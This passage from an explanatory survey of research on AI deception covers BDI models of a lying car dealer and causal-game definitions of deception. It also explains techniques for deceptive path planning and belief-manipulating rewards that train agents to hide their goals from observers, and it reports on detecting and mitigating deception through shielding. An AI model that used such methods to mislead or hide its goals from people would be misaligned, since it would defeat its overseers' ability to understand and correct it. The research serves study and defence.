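6. The buyer compares its trust with a threshold of its own, 0.25 if it is "credulous" and 0.75 if it is "sceptical". If its trust is too low, it believes the opposite of what the dealer said.
7. The buyer uses this belief to decide whether to buy.

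The program has no instruction to lie. The rule that picks "yes" checks only that the answer would lead the buyer to the desired conclusion, so an honest dealer with a good car could run the same rule. The answer is deceptive because the dealer wants the buyer to believe something that contradicts the dealer's own beliefs.

### How a sceptic deceives itself

If the dealer's skill and its confidence in its model are both 0.8, the results against a sceptical buyer are as follows.

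| Dealer | Buyer's trust | Estimated chance of success | Dealer's answer | Buyer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 0.8 | 0.51 | Safe | Safe, so it buys |
| Cautious | 0.8 | 0.51 | Not safe | Not safe |
| Reckless | 0.4 | 0.26 | Safe | Not safe |
| Cautious | 0.4 | 0.26 | Not safe | Safe, so it buys |

In the last row, the dealer tells the truth because it fears failure, but the buyer takes the truth for a lie and buys the unsafe car. Sarkadi and colleagues call this unintended deception and consider it their most significant result, since it means that a buyer's scepticism can help a dealer deceive without trying to. A credulous buyer with the same low trust would have believed the honest answer and not bought the car.

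The result depends heavily on step 6. If trust is the probability that an answer is true, a sceptic with a trust of 0.7 rejects an answer that it considers 70% likely to be true and becomes certain of the opposite. A buyer who used Bayes' rule or suspended judgement would not do this. The dealer's estimate is also a poor forecast. In the first row it is 0.51, although the buyer's rules ensure that the lie works. Because the dealer multiplies its three numbers, a cautious dealer that scores 0.9 on each gets 0.73 and still tells the truth.

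A dealer could deliberately mislead a sceptic by telling a truth that it expects the sceptic to reject. This dealer can't, because its simulation always assumes that the buyer believes the answer. Sarkadi and colleagues note that such a double bluff requires a higher order of theory of mind than they gave their agents. The later paper *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* uses an evolutionary game to study societies of agents with different levels of theory of mind, and argues that deception drives the higher levels to emerge.

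### Lies, bluffs and half-truths

Once a program represents beliefs explicitly, a logician can classify kinds of dishonesty by comparing what the speaker says with what it believes. Besides lies, these include half-truths, which are true but misleading statements such as Mary's reply about Valentino, and bluffs. A bluffer says something without believing either that it is true or that it is false, which philosophers often call bullshit. Chiaki Sakama and others have written such definitions in modal logic, which adds operators such as "the agent believes that" to ordinary logic.

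Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues took another route in 2023 and defined deception without reference to anything stored inside the agent. Their definitions use a causal game, which is a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs with arrows showing what influences what. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, state them as follows:

- An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it is false.
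- An agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome gives it sufficient reason to choose its policy over some alternative. Roughly, if the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would not mind switching to the alternative.
- A deceiver deceives an observer about a proposition if it intentionally causes the observer's decision, the observer falsely believes the proposition, and the deceiver does not believe it.

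The two approaches give different results for variations of the car sale. In the first three rows, the buyer believes the dealer and therefore buys the car.

| Situation | Logical account | Causal-game account |
|---|---|---|
| The dealer knows the car is unsafe and calls it safe | Lie | Deception about safety |
| The dealer has no idea whether the car is safe and calls it safe, but it isn't | Bluff | Deception about safety |
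| The car is safe but its engine is failing, and the dealer mentions only that it is safe | Half-truth | Deception about whether the car is worth buying |
| The dealer calls an unsafe car safe, and the buyer doesn't believe it | Lie | No deception |
| The dealer calls an unsafe car safe, and the buyer believes it but would have bought the car anyway | Lie | No deception |

The logical account classifies what the dealer says, while the causal account classifies what the dealer brings about, so a sentence's truth matters in the causal account only through its effects. In the third row, a check for deception about safety alone would clear the dealer, so the check has to cover the right proposition. Sarkadi and colleagues also recognise that a true answer can deceive, but their definition requires the deceiver to believe that the observer's conclusion is false, which excludes a dealer who bluffs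 about something it knows nothing about.

The last row shows a drawback of defining belief by behaviour. Most people would say that this buyer has been fooled about the car's safety, but under the causal account, what the buyer thinks about safety isn't a belief because it doesn't affect the buyer's decision.

### Testing for intention in a war game

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a signalling game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its type and chooses to defend its position or retreat. The observer sees the action and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if the observer doesn't attack, and another point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

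In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the observer attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending and would get 1 by retreating. Over many games, the signaller averages 2.9 points, compared with 2.8 if it defended when strong and retreated when weak.

To test for intention, suppose that the observer is certain not to attack. A weak signaller would then get 3 points for retreating and 2 for defending, so it would choose the honest policy. It defends in the real game only to prevent an attack, and therefore intends to prevent one. The observer acts exactly as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, so under the causal definition it falsely believes that the signaller is strong, even though it gives "strong" a probability of 0.9, which is correct on the evidence.

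The weak signaller doesn't believe that it is strong, so it also meets the last condition. But it defends whether it is weak or strong, so by the same behavioural test it doesn't believe that it is weak either. It can still count as a deceiver because the definition requires only that the deceiver not believe the falsehood.

### Training agents to stay honest

Sahbane and colleagues turned these definitions into a program that checks a policy for deception about a chosen proposition. The program tests each condition in every possible starting situation. The researchers then trained signallers in two games with a minimal form of reinforcement learning, in which the signaller tried random policies against an observer whose policy was fixed.

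The first game was the war game. In the second, the signaller saw a number from 0 to 2 and sent a number to the observer, which had to bet on the number the signaller had seen. The signaller usually scored when the bet was right. In one game in ten, it could score more if the observer bet on the next number up (or on 0, if the true number was 2). Even if the signaller misled it in all of those games, the observer did best to follow the signal, because it would still be right 90% of the time, compared with a third of the time by guessing.

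| Training method | War game | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Best policy overall, deceptive | Best policy overall, deceptive |
| Path-specific objective | Best honest policy | Honest, but learned nothing useful |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

A path-specific objective removes the signaller's influence on the observer's decision during training. In the war game, the signaller was then trained only to choose the action that suited its type. In the number game, it could score only by influencing the observer. Without that influence, every policy scored equally well, so it had no incentive to report the number. The same method would stop an agent from learning to teach or coordinate.

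Shielding starts from a policy that is known to be honest and adopts a better-scoring policy only if that policy passes the check. This kept useful communication and ruled out the deceptive policy, but lowered the signaller's score by 0.1 points per war game.

The evidence is thin, as Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge. Both games last a single turn, and their best policies are easy to work out by hand. The check may become unworkable with many starting situations. Shielding needs an honest policy to begin with and a list of propositions to protect. If that list covers only safety, a shielded car dealer could still keep quiet about engines.

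### Readable reasons and hand-written rules

The main strength of the explicit approach is that anyone can trace an answer to its cause. If the dealer calls the car safe, the program contains the desire that led to that answer and the rule that the dealer expected the buyer to apply. An inspector can lower the buyer's trust from 0.8 to 0.4 and work out what will change. By tabulating every outcome for every pairing of dealer and buyer, Sarkadi and colleagues found a form of deception that nobody had programmed.

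The drawback is that someone has to write all of this down. Sarkadi and colleagues leave methods for calculating trust, skill and confidence to other work. If a real buyer took the car to a mechanic, the dealer's simulation would be wrong, and nothing in the program would correct it. In his chapter of the handbook edited by Castagna and colleagues, Sarkadi adds that his dialogue models leave out the environment, which a deceiver could also use to manipulate beliefs. The models therefore couldn't represent red's trick of gathering wood where the observer will see it.

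### Can a trained policy intend to deceive?

Sarkadi's chapter argues that programs that learn from data and produce fake news are tools, because they cannot work out what to tell whom in order to deceive, and that the intention to deceive lies with the people who use them. Sarkadi and colleagues insist that a deceptive agent needs a model of the observer's mind, because without one, any false belief the agent causes might come from a random action.

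The causal definition lets us distinguish a purposeful action from a random one without looking for such a model. Suppose training has taught red to gather first in the two-turn game, which earns it 2 points instead of 1. If the observer were certain to leave anyway, approaching first would be worth 3, and further training would teach red to approach. Red therefore gathers in order to affect the observer. A red agent that gathers on one turn in five out of fixed habit would keep doing so even if the observer were certain to leave, so it fails the test for intention.

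One objection is that the test depends on what an agent would choose, while a finished policy may no longer choose anything. If the designers stop training red and place it opposite an observer who always leaves, it will keep gathering and lose a point each time. Sahbane and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently, which seems to describe red together with its training process better than red alone. On this view, the intention explains how the policy came about, but the policy itself may have no intention.

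The explicit approach faces a similar difficulty. The dealer's desire is a formula a programmer wrote, and calling it "desire" doesn't settle whether the program wants anything. But the dealer does have a process that compares answers by their effect on the buyer and picks one for that reason, which helps in explaining a particular sale or deciding who is responsible for it. The behavioural test is more useful for detecting and preventing deception, because it applies to both the dealer and trained red and doesn't depend on finding a desire written in the code.

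## How do planning agents hide their goal from an observer?

The car dealer in the previous section misled its buyer with a single answer, but an agent that has to travel to its goal gives an observer evidence with every step. Researchers in deceptive planning look for routes that reach the goal but keep the observer unsure what it is for as long as possible.

### Guessing a destination from a route

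Suppose agents walk on an open grid, one square north, south, east or west at a time. Red agents are going to the target, which is six squares east and two north of the start. Green agents are going to the wood, which is two squares east and six north of the start. The start, the target and the wood are all eight steps from one another.

Many goal-recognition programs assume that an agent takes a cheap route to wherever it is going. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner proposed in 2010 that the observer compare, for each possible goal, the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions with the cheapest plan that avoids them. For movement on a map, Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), use a simpler measure that gives almost the same probabilities:

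cost difference = cheapest cost from the current square to the goal − cheapest cost from the start to the goal

The goal with the lowest cost difference is the most likely. A common way to get probabilities is to give each goal a weight of exp(−cost difference) and divide each weight by the sum of all the weights.

| Square | Steps left to target | Steps left to wood | Cost difference for target | Cost difference for wood | Probability of target |
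|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 east, 0 north | 5 | 7 | −3 | −1 | 0.88 |
| 2 east, 2 north | 4 | 4 | −4 | −4 | 0.50 |
| 3 east, 2 north | 3 | 5 | −5 | −3 | 0.88 |

A red agent that walks due east reveals its goal on its third step, with five still to go. If it walks two squares east and two north before turning towards the target, it reveals its goal with three steps to go. Both routes take eight steps, so hiding the goal for longer doesn't lengthen the route here.

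The cost difference depends only on the start and the current square, so the observer can calculate a map of probabilities in advance. A deceiver that knows the method can calculate the same map. The observer also ignores the route the agent took between the two squares, so if an agent has already been to the wood and left, the observer judges it only by where it is now.

### The last deceptive point

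Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the real goal is then more probable than any other, and deceptive if it isn't. The last deceptive point is the final deceptive step on a route, after which the real goal remains the most probable. They measure how late this point comes by how much closer to the goal the agent has got. A red agent that turns at two east and two north has cut its distance from 8 steps to 4, so it scores 4. Counting the steps taken would be misleading, because an agent could postpone its last deceptive point indefinitely by circling the wood.

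A deceiver can't stay hidden all the way to the goal. Let *a* be the cheapest cost from the start to the real goal, *b* the cost from the start to a decoy, and *c* the cost between the real goal and the decoy. On the cheapest route between the two goals, the cost differences are equal at this distance from the real one:

radius = (c + a − b) / 2 = (8 + 8 − 8) / 2 = 4

With several decoys, the smallest such value is the cutoff. Any step closer to the real goal than that is truthful, whatever route the agent took.

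The formula gives how near the agent can get while disguised, but not how many extra steps the disguise takes. Suppose walls turn the open grid into three corridors, each eight squares long, joining the start, the target and the wood. The distances are the same, so the radius is still 4. But red's first step down the direct corridor now reveals its goal. To stay hidden, it has to walk to the wood first, and it then looks like a green agent until it is halfway along the corridor to the target. The trip takes 16 steps instead of 8. A human observer would probably recognise the goal sooner, when the agent reached the wood and kept walking.

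Masters and Sardina compared four strategies on 50 problems, using maps from computer games with three false goals added to each. The turning point in the table is a square about one radius from the real goal, on the way to the decoy. The last two columns give the share of routes that were still deceptive halfway to the radius and just before it.

| Strategy | Average path cost | Extra cost | Deceptive halfway | Deceptive at the end |
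|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | – | 40% | 12% |
| Go to the decoy, then to the goal | 375.2 | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Go to the turning point, then to the goal | 245.2 | 14% | 76% | 74% |
| Same, but favour the decoy where routes are otherwise similar | 245.6 | 14% | 72% | 70% |
| Same, but avoid every truthful square on the way | 248.7 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Full deception up to the radius therefore made the journey only 15% longer, about a fifth of the increase from visiting the decoy. Finding these routes took about 700 times as long as finding routes that head straight for the turning point, because the program calculated the probabilities for each square as it searched. Preparing a map of these probabilities in advance would remove most of that delay.

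These results hold when the observer assumes that agents act rationally and is naive, meaning that it doesn't expect deception. Masters and Sardina consider this reasonable for a first encounter but expect an observer who meets the deceiver repeatedly to adapt. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, by Price, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, extends the approach beyond movement to planning problems in general. One of the tools it uses is the landmark, a fact that every plan for a given goal must make true at some point.

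### Rewards that depend on the observer's belief

A planner that maximises deception has no way to tell how much deception is worth. Ornik and Topcu (2018), in *Deception in Optimal Control*, put the observer's belief into the reward itself. Besides the agent's state and action, their belief-induced reward depends on what the observer currently believes:

reward = L(agent's state, observer's belief, agent's action)

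The planner then combines the agent's state and the observer's belief into one larger state. In the earlier two-turn game, for example, reaching the second turn is worth 2 points to red if the observer's belief is 0.2 and nothing if it is 0.8. The larger state resembles the pairs in an interactive POMDP, but the calculation is much easier because this observer makes no decisions. Standard planning methods can find the best policy as long as the observer's next belief depends only on its current belief and on what the agent has just done.

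In the main example, robbers target one of three banks, and the police have to guess which. The robbers gain 10 points for each time step at their bank if the police suspect another one, and lose 10 if the police suspect the right one. At each step, the police reconsider with probability 0.1. When they do, they pick at random among the banks that the robbers have just moved closer to or are standing in. Once the robbers are at their bank, the police therefore take ten steps on average to identify it.

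Robbers who go straight to their bank and stay there lose close to 10 points per step in the long run, the worst possible result. The best policy earns about 3.9 points per step. The robbers stay at the bank until the police realise it is their goal, walk towards another bank until the police believe that one is the goal, and then return. Forbidding them to enter one of the false banks made almost no difference, because they could use the other as a decoy, but forbidding both greatly reduced their earnings.

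Ornik and Topcu also consider an observer who knows the agent's goal but sees the agent only some of the time. In their camouflage example, the agent can move under cover, which loses it 5 points per step but lowers the observer's probability of spotting it to 0.1. The agent earns more points the closer it is to its goal, but none while the observer's estimate of its position is within one square of the truth. The best policy is to approach under cover and stay hidden until the observer finds the agent. The agent then walks away in the open so that the observer follows, and returns under cover.

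Both tricks keep working because these observers have no memory. Ornik and Topcu acknowledge this and suggest testing more advanced observers, such as those that infer rewards from behaviour.

### An observer who allows for detours

Real travellers make detours, and chance can affect where they end up. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) gives the observer a maximum-entropy model, which assumes that agents prefer low-cost routes but choose with some randomness. When each action has only one possible result, the model resembles the rule for walking routes that Doering and colleagues used. The probability of a route to a given goal is proportional to exp(−cost/α), and a higher α means that the observer expects more inefficiency. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each goal from the route so far.

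At each step, the deceiver incurs a penalty that depends on the probabilities the observer assigns to the possible goals. When the deceiver is trying to show a false goal, the penalty is 1 plus the probability of the real goal minus that of the most likely decoy. When it is trying to hide the true goal, the penalty is the sum of the differences in probability between every pair of goals, with each pair counted twice.

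| Observer's probability of the real goal (one decoy) | Penalty when showing the false | Penalty when hiding the true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

An agent that hides the true therefore pays as much for an observer who is wrongly convinced as for one who is rightly convinced.

Savas and colleagues find the policy with the lowest total penalty by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. They solve for the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. One constraint makes the agent leave each state as often as it enters it, and another makes it reach its real goal with the highest achievable probability. If the solution has the agent going east from a square 0.6 times on average and north 0.2 times, its policy there is to go east with probability 0.75. A second linear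 programme then picks the quickest of the equally deceptive policies, because the agent could otherwise stay indefinitely in states that carry no penalty.

The best way for an agent to hide its goal depends on how efficiently the observer expects it to move. In one small test map, the agent could mislead an observer who expected near-perfect efficiency just by avoiding the squares an efficient agent would use. At higher values of α, meaning the observer expected less efficient movement, the agent had to move closer to the decoy. At α = 20 and above, it took the shortest path, because an observer who expects almost random movement learns nothing from a detour.

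In the first of two user studies, 320 people saw part of a route on a small grid with obstacles and guessed which of two goals the agent was heading for. The new method produced wrong guesses ten times as often as the shortest path, and twice as often as a method Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa published in 2015, which improves a route step by step and can get stuck on a mediocre one. Masters and Sardina's simplest strategy, visiting the decoy goal first, also worked well.

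These methods performed differently in the second study, which had 240 people and four possible goals. The decoy nearest the real goal was a poor choice, because the route that visited it was the same as the shortest path. The new method misled significantly more people. It did no better than the 2015 method on people's first guesses, but when people also named a second choice, their two guesses were less likely to include the real goal.

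Savas and colleagues also planned a trip across Manhattan using recorded traffic speeds. When the agent needed at least a 0.8 probability of arriving within 30 minutes, it took a shortest route. A 40-minute limit gave it time to head for a decoy first.

### Keeping several rewards plausible

Each of these planners needs an explicit model of the observer. Liu and colleagues, who doubt that such a model will match the real observer, instead build a deceiver from what it already knows about its own possible goals. For each candidate reward function, one real and the others false, the deceiver has a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. Their ambiguity model chooses each action as follows:

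1. For each candidate, it adds up how far every action so far has fallen short of the best one available.
2. It converts these totals into probabilities with the same exponential rule as before.
3. It considers only actions that make progress towards the real goal, and leaves out candidates for which an action would no longer make sense.
4. It picks the action that leaves the probabilities most even, which it measures by entropy.

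For example, suppose red is two squares east of the start on the open grid. A step north would leave the probabilities of target and wood at 0.5 each, with an entropy of 1 bit. A step east would leave them at 0.88 and 0.12, with an entropy of 0.53 bits, so red goes north. Without step 3, the agent tends to zigzag between the goals. But step 3 also prevents the detour that the three corridors require, so there the agent would take the direct corridor and reveal its target.

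Their other method, the irrationality model, gives extra weight to actions that make little sense for any candidate goal. Liu and colleagues compared both methods with an honest agent on 40 path-planning layouts and 10 Pac-Man maps. They scored each route by subtracting the real goal's probability from that of the leading false goal and averaging the result over the route. The honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguity model −0.16, and the irrationality model −0.13 on its milder setting and −0.009 on its stronger one. All three deceptive agents did significantly better than the honest one, but the real goal still looked more likely on average than the leading false one, though only slightly for the stronger irrationality model. That model sometimes took a path more than four times as long as the honest agent's.

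### Learning to be ambiguous without a map

Liu and colleagues calculated their path-planning Q-functions from full knowledge of the environment. An agent could in principle learn them by trial and error instead, but when Lewis and Miller (2023) tried this in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, the ambiguity model performed badly. Each Q-function came from a learner that was trained to go honestly to one goal. The deceptive route ran through squares that none of the learners had visited often, so their estimates there were poor.

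The deceptive exploration ambiguity model (DEAM) trains all the learners together while following the deceptive policy. Each learner suggests an action, and DEAM chooses among these actions by entropy, with a lot of randomness at first. All the learners then learn from the result. The agent therefore practises on the squares it will use. DEAM also works with continuous actions, such as choosing a speed and a direction.

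Lewis and Miller tested DEAM on the same 40 layouts. Its routes were 1.1 times as long as the shortest path, compared with 1.6 times for the ambiguity model trained by trial and error. DEAM settled on a route after about 70% of its 2.4 to 3 million training steps, while the older model had not settled by the end. Averaged over whole routes, the probability the observer assigned to the real goal did not differ significantly between the two models. In the continuous version, the older model seemed more deceptive late in the journey only because it sometimes never reached its goal. The goal of an agent that wanders at random is hard to infer, so a measure of deception is of little use without a measure of success.

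### Deceiving an observer who infers rewards

The observers described so far watch one journey and choose from a list of goals. An observer who uses inverse reinforcement learning instead watches many examples of behaviour and estimates the reward function that would explain them. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization*, the 2025 paper that distinguishes diversionary, targeted and equivocal deception, shows how to mislead this kind of observer.

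The method adds a term to the planner's objective, a technique known as regularisation. Like Savas and colleagues, the researchers plan in terms of how often the system takes each action in each state. The added term depends on the type of deception:

- Diversionary deception rewards a pattern of behaviour that is far from the honest one.
- Targeted deception penalises any distance from a chosen false pattern.
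- Equivocal deception penalises any difference between the time spent in real goal states and in false ones.

A weight β sets how much the term counts. The paper proves that the reward lost through deception is at most proportional to β, so a designer can choose a maximum loss and calculate the largest β the bound allows.

The researchers simulated a defended network of five machines, with one or two real machines and the rest decoys. The observer saw 500 runs of 500 steps each, estimated the rewards, and attacked the machine that seemed most important. The results below are for one real machine and an observer who used a neural network to estimate rewards.

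| Deception | β | Attacks on the real machine in 100 trials | Share of reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99–100 | 100% |
| Diversionary | 0.4 | 0 | at least 98% |
| Targeted | 0.02 | 0 | at least 99.9% |
| Equivocal | 50 | 36 | at least 99.9% |

Deception at these settings also misled two other inverse-reinforcement-learning methods, although their estimates fluctuated under equivocal deception. Putting more weight on deception did not always help. With diversionary deception at β = 0.9, the observer attacked the real machine 42 times in 100. Higher weights tended to make all the machines look equally important, so the observer sometimes hit the real one by chance.

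Deception reduced performance far less here than in path-planning, where it raised path cost by 15%. The main reason is probably the decoys, which earn only 1% as much as a real machine. The system can therefore change their behaviour with little loss of earnings, while a lone traveller has to make every detour itself.

### When the planner is wrong about the observer

Nearly all this work assumes that the observer only watches and that the planner knows how the observer reasons. A few experiments show what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

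Small errors in an agent's model of the observer may do little harm. Ornik and Topcu gave their robbers a policy designed for police who reconsider with probability 0.1, then changed the true probability. The robbers' earnings hardly changed until the error exceeded 0.1, after which they fell noticeably. When the robbers knew only that the probability lay between 0.05 and 0.2, and planned for the worst case, they earned about 3.5 points per step instead of 3.9. Their earnings fell more when they could not see what the police believed.

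People differ from the assumed observer in other ways. Liu and colleagues showed partial routes to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the route, the participants did little better than chance at guessing the destination, even when the agent was honest. Early on, they tended to rate a false goal as more likely than an honest agent's real one, presumably because they expected a trick. The deceptive agents still misled them after three-quarters of the route, when the goal-recognition program had generally identified the real goal. However, the participants had little at stake, and people with more to lose might have looked more closely.

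In the most direct test, Lewis and Miller replaced the passive observer with a pirate that tried to reach the goal before the agent, which was carrying an asset there. The pirate used the assumed method to guess the goal and headed for the most likely one. On the grid maps, it caught the honest agent in 64.5% of trials and DEAM in 54.0%. The ambiguity model with full knowledge of the map did almost as well as DEAM, at 57.1%. The version trained by trial and error tried to deceive the pirate but was caught in 79.5% of trials, more often than the honest agent.

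Even DEAM's deception sometimes backfired. In some trials, a detour lowered the probability the pirate assigned to the real goal, but not enough to change its guess, so the agent lost time and the pirate kept coming. In others, the pirate switched to a false goal, but that goal lay on the way to the real one. The planner modelled the pirate's beliefs correctly in these trials, but it didn't model where the pirate was or what it would do next.

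An observer who expects deception is a different problem. Lewis and Miller argue that ambiguous moves are harder for any observer to read, whatever method it uses. The open grid shows a limit to this. Suppose that green agents choose at random among the 28 shortest routes to the wood. Only six of those routes pass through the square two east and two north of the start, but a red agent that follows the best deceptive plan passes through it every time. An observer who knows this and sees an agent there calculates:

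P(red) = 1 / (1 + 6/28) = 0.82

The naive observer is still at 0.5. As in the signalling game, red could lower the figure by sometimes acting openly, here by taking routes that reveal its goal sooner. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* also leaves observers who expect and react to deception to future work.

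## How can an agent be rewarded for misleading others?

The planners in the previous section computed deceptive routes from a model of the observer or from estimates of each goal's value. A designer can also let an agent learn how to mislead by adding a reward for misleading others during training. *AI Deception* calls training that builds deception into the objective "deceptive reinforcement learning", and distinguishes it from deception that emerges without such an incentive.

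The designer has to base red's reward on what its actions reveal, because red never makes any statements and a penalty for true ones would have no effect.

### Charging an agent for the information it gives away

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, studied an agent that knows which of several goals is worth reaching and an observer that must infer this by watching it. They wanted to train the agent without an observer or a model of one, because practising against others can be costly or dangerous, for example with expensive robots or real financial trades. They therefore reduced the agent's reward according to how much information its actions revealed about its goal.

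Bayes' rule shows how to measure this. For an observer who knows the agent's policy for each goal:

P(goal after the action) / P(goal before) = P(action | goal) / P(action)

P(action) is the probability of the action averaged over all the goals. The left-hand side is the Bayes factor from the running example. The mutual information between goal and action is the average logarithm of this ratio for the true goal:

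information = average of ln [ P(action | true goal) / P(action) ]

The average covers every goal, situation and action, weighted by how often each occurs. In the running example, the goals are red's and green's. The table shows how the information changes if red changes its policy while green still gathers 80% of the time.

| Red's chance of approaching | Chance of approaching, averaged over both colours | Information per action |
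|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.193 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.051 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.075 |

The information is lowest when red behaves exactly like green. If red always gathers, it gives itself away slightly, because an observer who knows this can tell that any agent that approaches is green. The information can never fall below zero, so an agent can at best reveal nothing to the observer. This method therefore teaches an agent to hide the truth, but not to make the observer believe something false.

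Strouse and colleagues train the agent to maximise its average task reward plus β times the information its actions reveal about its goal. A positive β rewards the agent for revealing its goal, and a negative β penalises it for doing so. In practice, they add a term to the reward at every step, equal to β times the gap between the agent's policy for its actual goal and its policy averaged over all goals. They measure this gap with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With a negative β, training makes the agent's behaviour in its current situation more similar across goals. It also steers the agent towards later situations where it can act the same way whatever its goal.

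Another version is for observers who can see where an agent is but not what it does, such as someone who sees a robot arm move but can't measure the forces in its joints. It penalizes the agent for the information its location gives about its goal, so the program has to count how often the agent visits each location under each goal.

If an agent's actions carry no information about its goal, no observer can use them to guess the goal better than chance. If they carry some, a particular observer may still fail to use it, because the information measure includes patterns that this observer may be unable to detect.

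### What agents learned from the information charge

The first test used a five-by-five grid with goals in the top left and top right corners. The agent gained a point for reaching the correct goal and lost one for reaching the wrong one. When Strouse and colleagues rewarded the agent for sharing its goal, it moved left or right on its first step. When they penalised it for revealing the goal, it went straight up as far as it could without lengthening its route, then turned. Red used the same strategy on the open grid in the previous section, but Strouse and colleagues gave their agent no rule for how observers interpret routes.

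Strouse and colleagues then froze the agent's policy and trained an observer to race the agent to the goal. The observer took about 30% longer to arrive when the agent hid its goal than when the agent shared it, and the agent won more often by a similar margin. Agents rewarded for neither hiding nor sharing fell in between, though closer to the ones that shared. There were five agents of each kind, and for each one the researchers trained ten observers and reported only the best. This makes the result more convincing, since even the best observer did worse when the agent hid its goal.

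Concealment did not require a longer route in this grid, because the agent could choose among equally short ones. In a second game, agents had to collect a key before they could open one of two doors. The agent could take a key that fitted only its own door, or walk further for a master key that fitted both. The observer had a shorter way to the doors, so it would win if it learned early which door to go to. Agents trained without a penalty always took the specific key, and the observer beat or tied with them in nearly every game. With a penalty, the agent learned to take the master key in only about half of the training runs. In those runs, the observer beat or tied with it in far fewer than half of the games.

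In the reviews of the work published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer praised the use of a single number, β, for both cooperation and competition. Another complained that Strouse and colleagues offered a solution without formally stating the problem, and asked for a game in which penalizing the agent for revealing information is demonstrably a good strategy. A third pointed out that the added reward term never fades out, so it permanently changes which behaviour is best. This was intended in the key game, where the agent gave up reward in solo training to do better against an opponent later. But the agent is penalized for revealing its goal even if nobody is watching or the observer already knows it.

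### The game Rescue the General

Aitchison and colleagues instead reward an agent according to its estimated effect on each observer's belief. They call this method Bayesian belief manipulation and tested it in Rescue the General, the game of soldiers and lumberjacks described in the first section.

The main scenario has one red player, one green player and four blue players, who start close together on a map of 32 by 32 tiles. The blue players have a marker pointing to the general, but red has to search. Each player has an identifying colour, so the others can remember what it did earlier. By default, a single shot kills a player up to five tiles away, and the shooter then has to wait ten turns before firing again.

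| Event | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red kills the general | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Blue rescues the general | −10 | 0 | 10 in total |
| Time runs out after 500 turns | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Green harvests a tree | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Blue's 10 points include small rewards for reaching the general and for each step towards the edge of the map. Aitchison and colleagues added these because two soldiers have to move the general together, which is hard to discover by chance. Red benefits from concealing its team because blue players who recognise it can shoot it, and those who don't may lead it to the general.

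### Turning an action into a bonus

The deception bonus for an action is minus the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor for the deceiver's true role:

bonus = −ln [ P(action | true role) / P(action) ]

P(action) is again an average, but here each role counts in proportion to the observer's current belief. Actions that help to conceal the role therefore earn a positive bonus, and actions that help to reveal it earn a negative one. In the running example:

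| Action | Task reward | Bayes factor for red | Bonus | Total if the bonus has weight 0.5 | Total if the bonus has weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 1 | 1.6 | −0.47 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gather | 0 | 0.4 | +0.92 | 0.46 | 0.92 |

Gathering earns 1 point less than approaching but brings a bonus that is 1.39 higher. Red therefore switches to gathering once the weight on the bonus exceeds 1/1.39, or about 0.72. It does this even if the observer never reacts, because the bonus depends only on the change in the observer's belief.

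The bonus also depends on the observer's current belief. If the observer is already 99% sure that the agent is red, approaching lowers red's reward by less than 0.01 and gathering raises it by only 0.03, so red has little reason to deceive. The information charge does not depend on what the observer has already learned, so it would still average 0.193 per turn for red's ordinary policy.

### Seeing an action through the observer's eyes

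In Rescue the General, players see different parts of the map, so a deceiver has to estimate how an action looks to the others. Suppose a red player shoots east, where the general is standing. The shot is strong evidence that the shooter is red to a blue soldier who knows the general is there and knows the shooter can see the general, but it reveals much less to a soldier who doesn't know the general is there.

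A player's behaviour depends on everything it has seen. The observer doesn't know what the deceiver has seen, so it has to estimate this, and the deceiver has to estimate the observer's estimate. Aitchison and colleagues use this second estimate in the formula to calculate how likely a player in each role would be to take the action if it had seen what the observer thinks the deceiver has seen.

They make three assumptions:

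1. Every player that isn't a deceiver updates its beliefs about roles by Bayes' rule.
2. Every player knows the policy of each role.
3. Agents reason no deeper than second-order theory of mind.

Aitchison and colleagues found the first assumption a useful approximation, even though the players in the experiments don't apply Bayes' rule explicitly. They based the third assumption on simulations of much smaller games by de Weerd and colleagues, and did not test whether deeper reasoning would help in Rescue the General.

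The second assumption matters most for what the bonus can achieve, because an observer who knows red's policy also knows about red's disguise.

### When the observer expects the disguise

As in the signalling game, an observer who knows that red gathers as often as green learns nothing from either action. Both bonuses are then −ln 1 = 0, but approaching is still worth 1 point, so red does better by approaching again. Once the observer notices this change, gathering is worthwhile again.

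Red has no reason to change its policy only if approaching and gathering are equally good when the observer correctly expects how often red does each. If the bonus has a weight of about 1.6, this happens when red approaches half the time. The bonus is then −0.36 for approaching and +0.26 for gathering, and each action is worth about 0.42 in total. An information penalty of the same weight leads to the same policy if green's policy stays fixed.

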